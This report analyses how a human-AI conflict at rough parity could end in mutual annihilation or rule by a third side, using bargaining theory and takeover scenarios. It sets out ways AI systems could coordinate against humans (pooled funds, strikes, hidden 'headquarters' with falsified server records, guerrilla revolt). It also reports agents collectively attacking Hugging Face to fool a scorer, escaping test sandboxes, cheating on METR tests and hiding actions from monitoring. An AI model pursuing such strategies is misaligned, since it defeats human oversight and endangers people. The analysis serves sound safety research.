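# Mutual annihilation and rule by a third side when humans and AI are evenly matched

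## The two outcomes, the sides, and what a decisive advantage is

A conflict between humans and advanced AI systems could end in mutual annihilation, which destroys both sides as functioning powers, or in third-party domination, in which a group that belongs to neither side ends up ruling both. Most writing about such a conflict assumes that one side wins, with either humans keeping control of the systems they build or the systems taking control from them. The other two outcomes become possible when neither side can defeat the other without unacceptable losses.

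The AI systems in these scenarios would have goals that conflict with human goals, and enough power and foresight to pursue them against human resistance. Nobody has fought a war with such systems, so claims about how one would go rest on game theory, the history of wars among humans, and some simulation. Most of these claims are arguments about what could happen rather than measurements.

### Decisive advantage and rough parity

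Whether a side could win outright depends on whether it could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes his definition, under which an AI system has this advantage when its technology and other strengths are great enough to bring it "complete world domination". This report uses "decisive advantage" for the same idea, meaning enough superiority for one side to impose its will on all others despite their resistance. A side that has this advantage may or may not use it. The 2016 paper treats gaining the advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps, and its model does not count the mere existence of an AI system with that much power as a catastrophe.

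*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a very high bar for a decisive advantage, requiring "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". Taken literally, this means that a side lacks a decisive advantage if there is even one threat it cannot stop, and nuclear weapons are the most obvious example. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) examines the case for a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. The paper is about states, but the same test applies to a conflict between humans and AI. An AI side that could beat every human army but would still lose its data centres to one surviving missile submarine does not hold a decisive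 advantage.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has ever held a decisive advantage. In the years after 1945, for example, only the United States had atomic bombs. Some think it could have dominated the world by dropping them on Soviet cities and building more while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Others doubt this, because the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army.

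Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opponent. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient today. The entry adds that domination may require much more power than threatening destruction does. A party can have the power to wreck its opponent long before it has the power to rule it, and both of the endings without a winner depend on that gap. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) calls the lower level a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths.

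Humans and AI are in rough parity when neither holds a decisive advantage and each can do the other grave harm. They need not be equally strong. A side with a 30% chance of winning is still in rough parity with its opponent if the opponent would suffer ruinous losses in winning.

How easily such a state could arise depends on how steeply military power rises with AI capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who want their country to race seem to imagine a level of AI that gives a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even those just one level below. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy.) The paper argues it is plausible that this AI would overwhelm a country with today's best AI but not a rival only slightly behind. The argument is about rival states, and the paper offers no data for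 it. If it also applies to humans facing hostile AI, humans whose own AI tools trail a little behind could stay in the contest, though it is unclear for how long.

### Five endings

A contest between the two sides could end in five ways. Under human control, humans decide what AI systems may do and can enforce the decision. Under AI control, AI systems hold that power over humans. In a peaceful division of power, each side keeps a share and either trades with the other or leaves it alone. Mutual annihilation is a conflict that ends both sides as functioning powers. This includes a war that kills all humans and disables all the AI systems involved, but also one that leaves scattered survivors and a few idle servers. Third-party domination is lasting rule over both sides by a third side, which is any group that acts separately from them. Such rule is oppression when the ruled cannot remove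 the ruler and the ruler exploits them or takes away their basic freedoms.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the peaceful division. It claims that several powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, avoidance of conflict, or indifference. If that holds for AI, the two disasters are rare exceptions. But the claim generalises from existing systems, none of which included advanced AI.

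A shorter scheme lists only three possibilities: humans keep full control, AI systems take full control, or the two share it. A critic added a fourth, in which control shifts endlessly among factions, arguing that neither "humans" nor "AI" is a stable unit. The critic also added the arrival of aliens and a universe in which intelligence is rare, and objected that the scheme neither defines "control" nor gives a way to measure it. The scheme's proponent replied that shifting factions are a special case of sharing, and that aliens and the rarity of intelligence fall outside the question because the scheme covers only the relationships open to humans and AI if both exist and interact.

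That condition excludes mutual annihilation by definition, because once both parties are gone there is no relationship to classify. Third-party domination fits the scheme, but poorly. If a small human clique rules, the outcome counts as humans keeping control, although nearly all of them have lost it. Rule by an AI system that stayed out of the fight counts as a victory for AI, although that system also rules the AI side that fought.

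Other classifications also fail to separate these two outcomes from others, for different reasons. *60+ Possible Futures*, a long catalogue of scenarios, sorts them by whether anyone builds AGI and whether humans survive it. A war that killed everyone and destroyed the machines would fall in the same category as one in which AI killed everyone and survived, and rule by a third side would be grouped with other futures in which humans survive. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinions instead, into three doctrines: "dominance", in which the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over everyone else; "extinction", in which humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably dies out; and "replacement", in which AI takes over much human work but leaves the political order standing. The first two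 doctrines involve an overwhelming winner and the third involves no such contest, so none of them starts from a balance between humans and AI.

Sotala writes that most discussion follows one scenario, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The concept of decisive advantage suits that scenario because it describes winning. An AI system whose attack destroyed both humanity and itself would never have held a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, so an analyst who looks only for that advantage will miss the danger.

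### The wide middle

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein in *AI and Society*, considers only AI systems with human-level power, which he describes as a wide "middle" of the range of AI capabilities. Systems much weaker than humans might have hostile goals but would pose little risk. Vastly stronger systems would have no more need to bargain with humans than a person has to bargain with an ant-hill. Systems in between could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or acts of chemical and biological terrorism, but would still have to consider how humans would respond.

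Expected value explains why a side with an overwhelming advantage has almost no reason to negotiate. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In Goldstein's example, two sides might fight over resources worth 1. If each has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, since the loser gets nothing. A peaceful deal would save the 0.2 that fighting would destroy. Now suppose one side has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources. War is worth about 0.98 to the stronger side and 0.01 to the weaker one, and a deal would save only 0.01.

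Goldstein also posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on an online forum, where readers attacked its restriction to AIs with roughly human-level power. One commenter denied that this range is wide. If it is narrow, AI might cross it so quickly that parity hardly matters. Another compared the danger to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. Goldstein would agree about systems far above the human level, which is why he leaves them out. But an AI within the range that stands to lose 20% of the pot by fighting has a reason to make a deal, unlike a hurricane or an asteroid.

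Inside the range, each side's best choice also depends on what it expects from the other. The standard tool here is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Goldstein's illustration is a choice between total war, which aims to incapacitate the enemy completely, and limited war, which may aim only at a better position in a later settlement. With his numbers, and with the human side's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

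| | AI side: total war | AI side: limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Human side: total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Human side: limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the human side expects the AI side to fight a total war, it gets 0.1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back, so it fights. If it expects the AI side to keep the war limited, it gets 0.4 by holding back and 0.3 by escalating, so it holds back. The AI side faces the same payoffs. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both sides fight without limits and one where both hold back. The second is better for both, but they may not reach it, because holding back has the higher expected value only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. The 50% figure depends on the invented payoffs, but every game with this structure has some such threshold.

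### Whether humans and AI can be sides at all

Both calculations assume that each side has a decision-maker whose choice the rest of that side will follow. Humanity has no such decision-maker, and it is far from obvious that AI systems would have one. Goldstein thinks the important question for AI is whether AI systems can make enough decisions together to amass the power to compete with human states, and he sketches several ways they could do so.

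One route is gradual. AI systems could poll one another online to settle on common preferences, pool money through cryptocurrencies without a human government's help, and punish defectors with cyberattacks. They might start with something small, such as a strike at a company that employs AI workers, and move on to shared projects, such as research that improves all their capabilities. Later, they could protect one another by raising funds for a police force that guards them against rogue humans and rogue AI. Once the force had grown enough to resist a small state, it could use threats to enforce taxes. Another route is through very large AI corporations, if they control great resources and consistently protect the interests of AI systems.

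AI systems might be able to fight a war against humans without a government of their own. Goldstein notes that most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war casualties. He imagines that AI systems have few or no rights within existing states, which would give them a motive to revolt. Loosely coordinated systems could fight as guerrillas. He worries most about states with weak institutions, where a successful revolt could produce an AI state that later fights human ones.

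The gradual route looks weakest at its start. The first AIs to strike and pool funds would be running on computers that humans own and can switch off, and Goldstein does not explain why the owners would tolerate this long enough for the route to work. The civil-war route needs less organisation, but the scattered rebels it produces are less like a side, since they cannot easily sign a peace or make one another keep it.

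AI agents have now organised themselves on a large scale in one real case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by METR, which evaluates AI systems. They found that in July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim was to learn how to fool the program that scored the test.

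That falls far short of a political side. The agents shared the narrow goal of a passing score and had no programme for dealing with humans beyond it. Their coordination sometimes collapsed into conflict. They were not unanimous either, since the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. The group also could not keep itself going. Activity fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified in the attack.

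Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a darker conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, measured against the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She was struck that agents helped their "peers" though this put them at a disadvantage, and did not free-ride. This bears on Goldstein's gradual route because free-riding is the usual reason groups fail to produce shared goods. Her percentage is an impression, and a takeover of a company is different from a contest between equals. Still, the incident makes it harder to dismiss the early steps of Goldstein's route as fantasy.

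A deeper objection, raised by a commenter on Goldstein's forum post, is that there is unlikely ever to be one unified human party and one unified AI party. Goldstein replied that his paper discusses this problem for AI but doesn't resolve it. AI systems may have as much to fear from one another as from humans. Sotala describes two AGI systems that could each win if they prepared for long enough, but are each pushed to act early in case the other moves first. Humans are divided too, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that a nation falling behind in AI may turn to sabotage or even missile strikes against the leading nation.

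Humans and machines could also form alliances with each other. A government and its AI systems might fight another government and its AI systems, which would be a war between states with new weapons. Goldstein replies that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players, so one powerful agent, a swarm of copies or a union of different systems could all fill the same role. This reply works if the main conflict is between humans and AI. It does not help with mixed cases, such as Sotala's story of a corporation that follows an AI adviser's strategy, while the adviser's code secretly sabotages rival AI projects, until the corporation dominates the world. "Human side" and "AI side" are therefore labels for the two main parties to a contest, if a contest takes that form, and some humans or machines may not be on the expected side. Amadori and colleagues say there could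 be "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overthrows the existing political and military authorities. People and machines who did that together would be a third side to everyone else.

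## How humans and AI could be evenly matched, and for how long

Humans and AI would bring very different things to a conflict, so rough parity would depend on whether each side had something that the other needed and could not seize. How long parity lasted would depend on how fast those holdings changed.

### What each side would hold

The human side would start with almost all the physical force, because people command the armies and nuclear weapons. They also run the power stations, chip factories and data centres that every AI system needs, and a developer can stop training or running a model long before anything like a war begins.

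The AI side would be fast and could multiply. A trained model is a file, so anyone with enough computers can run another copy, which starts with all the skill of the first. AI systems are also getting good at breaking into computers, and most human equipment now depends on software. During a break in training in September 2026, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, escaped from closed test environments and reached the live internet.

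The AI side would also gain from the work humans hand over to it. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a loop in which AI's growing share of the economy strengthens the incentive to develop AI further and give it more control. In the version Sotala later called "the gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another. They know this is risky, but they continue because the systems make money and too much now relies on them. Amadori and colleagues report the same worry about armed forces, whose commanders may delegate decisions to AI for fear of falling behind less hesitant rivals. If humans relied on AI this much, the AI side could do great harm just by stopping work.

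Each side therefore depends on the other, though not equally. Humans lived without AI until recently and could do so again, though this gets harder as they hand over more work to it. No AI system has kept running without power and hardware that people maintain. If the AI side killed the people who run the electricity grid without first replacing them, it would soon lose its computers.

### Strength in numbers

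AI systems might not need to be cleverer than people to match them. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that they could win by numbers alone. He assumes that around 2036 a developer builds a system that can do roughly any task a person could do remotely from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His estimate draws on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra.

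The AI copies would number more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, which might bring their number into the billions. Karnofsky thinks their economy could become at least as big as the human one.

The number of copies depends on how much computing each one needs. If each needed ten times as much as he assumes, there would be tens of millions instead of hundreds of millions, which is still more than any army. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that his conclusion depends on such large numbers, although it describes an AI takeover as plausible.

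A bigger problem for the argument is that the copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky concedes that if their hostility became obvious, humans could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. He thinks the AIs would therefore try to set up one or more "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might recruit people to rent it for them, or fake the records of a company's servers so its staff thought the machines were doing normal work. A headquarters could then gain enough allies and destructive power that humans would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

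Karnofsky treats this as a stage on the way to a complete AI victory. It also describes rough parity well, because humans could not easily remove the headquarters and the AIs inside could not yet rule the world. He doesn't estimate how long the stage would last. Humans might not know it had begun, since he expects the scale of the threat could stay ambiguous.

The argument depends on the AIs coordinating against humans, and Karnofsky sets aside the question of why they would. If they did not, the number of AIs would matter much less, because many copies would be working for the human side. Human defenders would probably rely on AI tools, which would help them only as long as the tools did not join the other side.

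### Enough power to wreck, too little to rule

An AI side could also reach parity through a few dangerous skills, without being numerous. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala examines "crucial capabilities" that could lead to catastrophe at any point between today's narrow systems and superintelligence, concentrating on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. A system that excelled at one of these could have a major strategic advantage even if it were mediocre at everything else.

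How much skill an AI needs to cause enormous harm depends on the defences it faces. The ability to design a dangerous pathogen gives less power over a world that can detect outbreaks early and produce vaccines fast. Better defences could therefore remove an AI side's major strategic advantage even if the AI stayed the same. Sotala points out that enormous harm does not require superhuman intelligence, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war.

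A major strategic advantage does not guarantee parity, however. In Sotala's scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems turn on humanity although they know they will probably fail, and they do catastrophic damage before humans contain them. Although these AIs would lose the war, they have reached parity if the prospect of such damage would make humans hold back, but not if humans would accept it in order to win.

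The damage could also change the balance afterwards, leaving humans less able to survive a second fight even if they won the first. Sotala warns that a catastrophe might weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next AI project to go wrong does even more harm.

### Mohseni's condition for human leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models mathematically how long humans could hold their own by bargaining with an AI that does not care about them at all. It examines when that AI would still prefer a deal that leaves humans as well off as they were before AI existed.

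The two sides divide one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Two quantities decide how much the AI will give up:

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it does not need humans at all.
- γ (gamma) is the cost that humans could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help.

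Set that maximum output at 1. Under a deal that keeps human labour and institutions going, the AI produces 1 − x. If bargaining fails, it takes all the resources but loses human help and suffers the cost of conflict, so it ends up with θ − γ. It prefers the deal when 1 − x is larger than θ − γ, which is the same as saying that

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

The right-hand side is human leverage. Its first part comes from the AI's need for humans, and its second from their ability to hurt it. Humans can stay as well off as before AI only if the share they need for that is smaller than their leverage. (This holds when γ is no larger than θ. For such a deal to be certain to exist, the share that sustains human labour must be below the limit too.)

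Suppose humans need 0.20 of the resources, θ is 0.9 and γ is 0.15. Their leverage is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, which is enough. The AI would produce 0.80 under a deal that gives humans exactly what they need, and 0.75 if it refused. Now suppose the AI's potential output grows tenfold while the damage humans can do stays the same in absolute terms. γ falls to 0.015 and leverage to 0.115, which is too little. As fractions of its new potential output, the AI would produce 0.80 with the deal and 0.885 without it.

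The same formula gives the other rows below, all for humans who need a share of 0.20:

| Situation | θ | γ | Human leverage | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| AI output up by half, human damage fixed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No, just short |
| AI output up tenfold, human damage fixed | 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.115 | No |
| AI output and human damage both up tenfold | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
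| AI fully independent | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |

The fourth row matters because Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that γ falls as AI capability grows. The assumption fits a weapon that does a fixed amount of damage, but not one that destroys a fixed fraction of the AI's equipment. Destroying a tenth of the data centres removes a tenth of the AI's computing, whether those data centres produce a little or a lot. For γ to fall in that case, the AI would have to scatter its hardware, protect it or disable the weapons. A more capable AI might well do so, but that is a claim about attack and defence, and the model contains no such claim.

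The share of resources humans need could also shrink. For computations, Mohseni sets this share at one divided by the productivity of resources in human hands, with productivity before AI set to 1. A need of 0.20 means AI has made those resources five times as productive. If it made them ten times as productive, humans would need only 0.10, and leverage of 0.115 would then be enough. Mohseni accepts that growth makes human needs easier to meet, but replies that it gives an uncaring AI no reason to meet them once it neither needs nor fears humans.

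The model measures bargaining leverage, not the odds of victory. Humans who were certain to lose a war could still have a high γ if the AI would lose much of its output in winning, which is close to rough parity. The condition shows that an acceptable deal exists, but an AI with enough bargaining power can push humans well below that level, and a deal may collapse if the AI can hide its strength or cannot credibly commit to keeping it. Only humans who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere would have this leverage.

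Losing leverage would also matter less if the AI did not want what humans have. Mohseni agrees that an AI that could meet its goals without taking anything from humans might leave them alone. But even without attacking them, it could make them poorer by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

### Fast and slow growth

In the example above, human leverage runs out once AI output has grown by half. If output doubled every year, that would take about seven months. If it doubled every five years, it would take about three years. These figures are illustrative, but the length of any period of parity would depend heavily on how fast AI progresses.

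Amadori and colleagues set out the case for a short period of parity. Some experts expect AI systems to take over most AI research, after which the limits of human researchers would no longer slow it down. Better systems would then build still better ones, and any gap between the leader and the rest would widen at an increasing rate. The experts are mostly thinking of rival states and companies. If the leader were an AI side acting for itself, it might go from weaker than humans to far stronger before either side realized they were evenly matched.

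There is some evidence that this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, has started. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI explained about 80% of the speed-up. However, the finding covers only skills that are easy to measure, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version.

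Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also lists reasons this could be wrong, including errors in the estimates and bottlenecks that nobody has hit yet. Some experts close to the work expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who according to Mowshowitz had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

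Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is progressing more slowly than the best-known forecasts imply. He says those forecasts rest on tests a computer can mark automatically, which favour neat tasks over the messy work people do in real jobs. Data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI show much weaker performance. On his reading, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems can finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, parity could last years longer than they suggest.

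Both could be partly right, since AI can improve quickly and still be worse at real work than its test scores suggest. But we can't learn much about θ from either kind of evidence. Software can improve in weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on humans: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Until then, part of human leverage will not shrink as AI output grows. At θ = 0.5, for example, humans would have leverage of at least 0.5 however much the AI produced.

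If humans are the weaker partner, AI's dependence on them could end abruptly. Mohseni compares this with what happened to horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But the economy might keep producing new tasks for humans, in which case AI's dependence on them need not end.

Parity could be brief even if AI progressed slowly. Governments and companies could hand essential work to mediocre systems faster than those systems improved. The AI side would then gain power over humans without becoming much more capable.

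### Where things stand in late 2026

AI systems can now work alone for long stretches on some tasks, but nobody can say exactly how long. METR usually measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That figure is uncertain because only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long.

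METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. METR (2026) reports that the model smuggled code into its interim answers to reveal hidden tests and, in another task, extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. METR considered none of the estimates a reliable measure of what the model could do.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evidence, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises it. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, but the systems were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the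 results useful, though the staff rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

OpenAI's internal figures also show rapid improvement from a low level. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. OpenAI concludes that humans remain central to its research.

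AI companies had a say in much of this evidence about their own models. OpenAI, for instance, had to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) says in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that Anthropic could edit the text, though METR signed off on the final version.

None of these measurements tests whether AI could survive without people. A system that can do a day's programming without help still runs on chips that people made, in buildings that people power and repair. Even the Hugging Face attack faded once the agents' runs ended.

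Humans also increasingly depend on AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical and OpenAI sells such agents, so the answers may be weak evidence about other workplaces. Still, the more people value AI systems, the more they would lose by switching them off.

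OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for two weeks in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Powerful Models for Two Weeks on Safety Grounds* (2026, in Russian). OpenAI also extended its monitoring of the models and estimated that this monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves.

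The second pause followed a September incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). After the 11-day pause, the company also resumed using its frontier models internally.

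The pauses are good evidence that humans can still halt advanced AI systems, which suggests that the balance in late 2026 is much closer to human control than to an even match. But OpenAI was stopping its own systems on its own computers, and there is no report that any resisted. It would be much harder to shut down systems that had copied themselves to rented servers abroad, or that hospitals and power grids relied on.

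Humans also have to notice a problem before they can decide to stop it. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

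## Why two sides might fail to agree on a peace both prefer

If humans and AI ever reached rough parity, both would have a reason to avoid war, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. They could agree beforehand on whatever division a war would have led to, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. An explanation of a war has to show what kept the two sides from a deal both would have preferred, as well as what each had to gain by fighting.

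### The bargaining model

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two people who must divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war.

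Goldstein applies the same model to humans and AI, but treats the cost of war as a share of the resources that fighting would destroy. Let p be the human side's chance of winning and d the share destroyed. The winner takes whatever is left, so war is worth p(1 − d) to humans and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the AI side. Each side wants at least that much from a deal, so a peaceful human share x has to satisfy

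p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which looks like a slip. In the earlier example with even odds and 20% destroyed, any split that gives the AI side between 0.4 and 0.6 is at least as good as war for both sides. The gap between the limits always equals d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. On this arithmetic, a war that would annihilate both sides should be the easiest to avoid.

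The argument assumes that the sides can divide whatever they are disputing. Some things that humans and AI might dispute look indivisible, such as control of the switch that turns the AI off. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because the sides can usually add payments or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible dispute is really a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them can't credibly promise to keep it. If war would give each side a 50% chance of controlling the switch, a coin toss would give them the same chances and destroy nothing, so both should prefer the toss. But the loser could still fight afterwards and would have no reason to honour the result. Treating indivisibility as a commitment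 problem leaves two broad explanations for war between rational opponents, poor information and the inability to commit.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, while humans think they have a 60% chance. Both expect war to destroy 20% of the resources. The AI side will demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the resources, and humans at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These demands add up to 1.04, which is more than the total available, so no deal can satisfy both.

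This deadlock requires a lot of optimism. If the two sides agree about the odds, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1. To rule out every deal, the total has to exceed 1/(1 − d), which is 1.25 when war would destroy 20%. When war would destroy half, the total would have to exceed 2, which is impossible because neither side can be more than 100% sure of winning. Disagreement over the odds therefore can't rule out a deal when both sides expect war to destroy at least half of everything, so it can't by itself explain a war that both expect to end in mutual annihilation.

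The two sides may fail to agree because they expect different amounts of damage from a war. An AI side that is 90% sure of winning and expects war to destroy only 10% of the resources will demand 81% of them. Humans who are 60% sure of winning and expect war to destroy 60% will demand 24%. These demands add up to 105% of the resources, so there is no deal, and the war could destroy even more than the humans feared.

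The two sides can also fail to reach a deal both prefer because one of them pushes too hard for better terms. Fearon shows that a side that doesn't know how much its opponent will tolerate often does best by making a demand that carries some risk of war. This can happen even when war would be ruinous. Suppose war would destroy 90% of the resources and the AI side can make one final offer. It thinks there is a 95% chance that humans put their chance of winning at 0.1 and would accept 0.01 of the resources, and a 5% chance that they put it at 0.9 and would hold out for 0.09. Humans would accept 0.09 in either case, which would leave the AI side with 0.91. Offering 0.01 would leave it with 0.99 if humans accept, so that offer is worth at least 0.95 × 0.99 on average, or about 0.94, which is more than 0.91.

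With these numbers, the AI side would do better on average by taking a 5% chance of a war that wrecks both sides. It would stop taking that risk if it thought the chance of war was higher than about 8%. But over twenty crises with a 5% risk each, the chance of at least one war would be 64%.

### Why talking might not settle it

Rational opponents should be able to resolve a disagreement by telling each other what they know. Fearon cites the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should estimate the same odds. A lasting disagreement therefore requires private information and a reason not to share it. For example, a side may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it so that the enemy can't prepare.

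Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Its government was willing to compromise, but it couldn't convince Russia by announcing how good its army was, because Russia would have had no reason to believe the claim.

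Threats can also be hard to believe. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because Russia had a reason to make them whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

To be convincing, a signal must involve a sacrifice that a weaker or less determined side would not want to make, as mobilising troops does. But Fearon warns that such signals can themselves raise the risk of war. An AI side would have a further problem, because some of its best weapons might work only once. Proving that it could break into a power grid, for example, would show the grid's owners which flaw to repair.

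Goldstein thinks that AI strength would be unusually hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no war against AI to learn from. The fighting might be over data and control of the internet rather than territory. Biological and chemical weapons may not work on machines. AI systems also make decisions far faster than people, and they can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. Even their developers have little insight into how they will pursue a goal. METR has already had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary software tests.

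However, two sides that both found the outcome impossible to predict might still arrive at the same estimate, such as even odds, and make a deal. Goldstein accepts this but gives several reasons why their estimates might diverge. AI systems and humans may analyse the same data differently. Humans may assume that AI will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. Both sides may bluff, and bluffs work better when little is known about AI strength.

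By Fearon's strict standard, only bluffing explains a war between fully rational opponents, because the other two reasons depend on someone reasoning badly or differently from the same facts. He finds such errors entirely plausible in real governments. They are probably at least as likely in a first encounter between humans and AI.

Goldstein's remedies include better tests of military abilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. But better information can also make war more likely. Powell points out that this happened when Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. By then British leaders believed that no concession they could live with would satisfy him. Similarly, an accurate test might convince humans that an AI side would soon be too strong to bargain with.

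### AI systems that hide their strength

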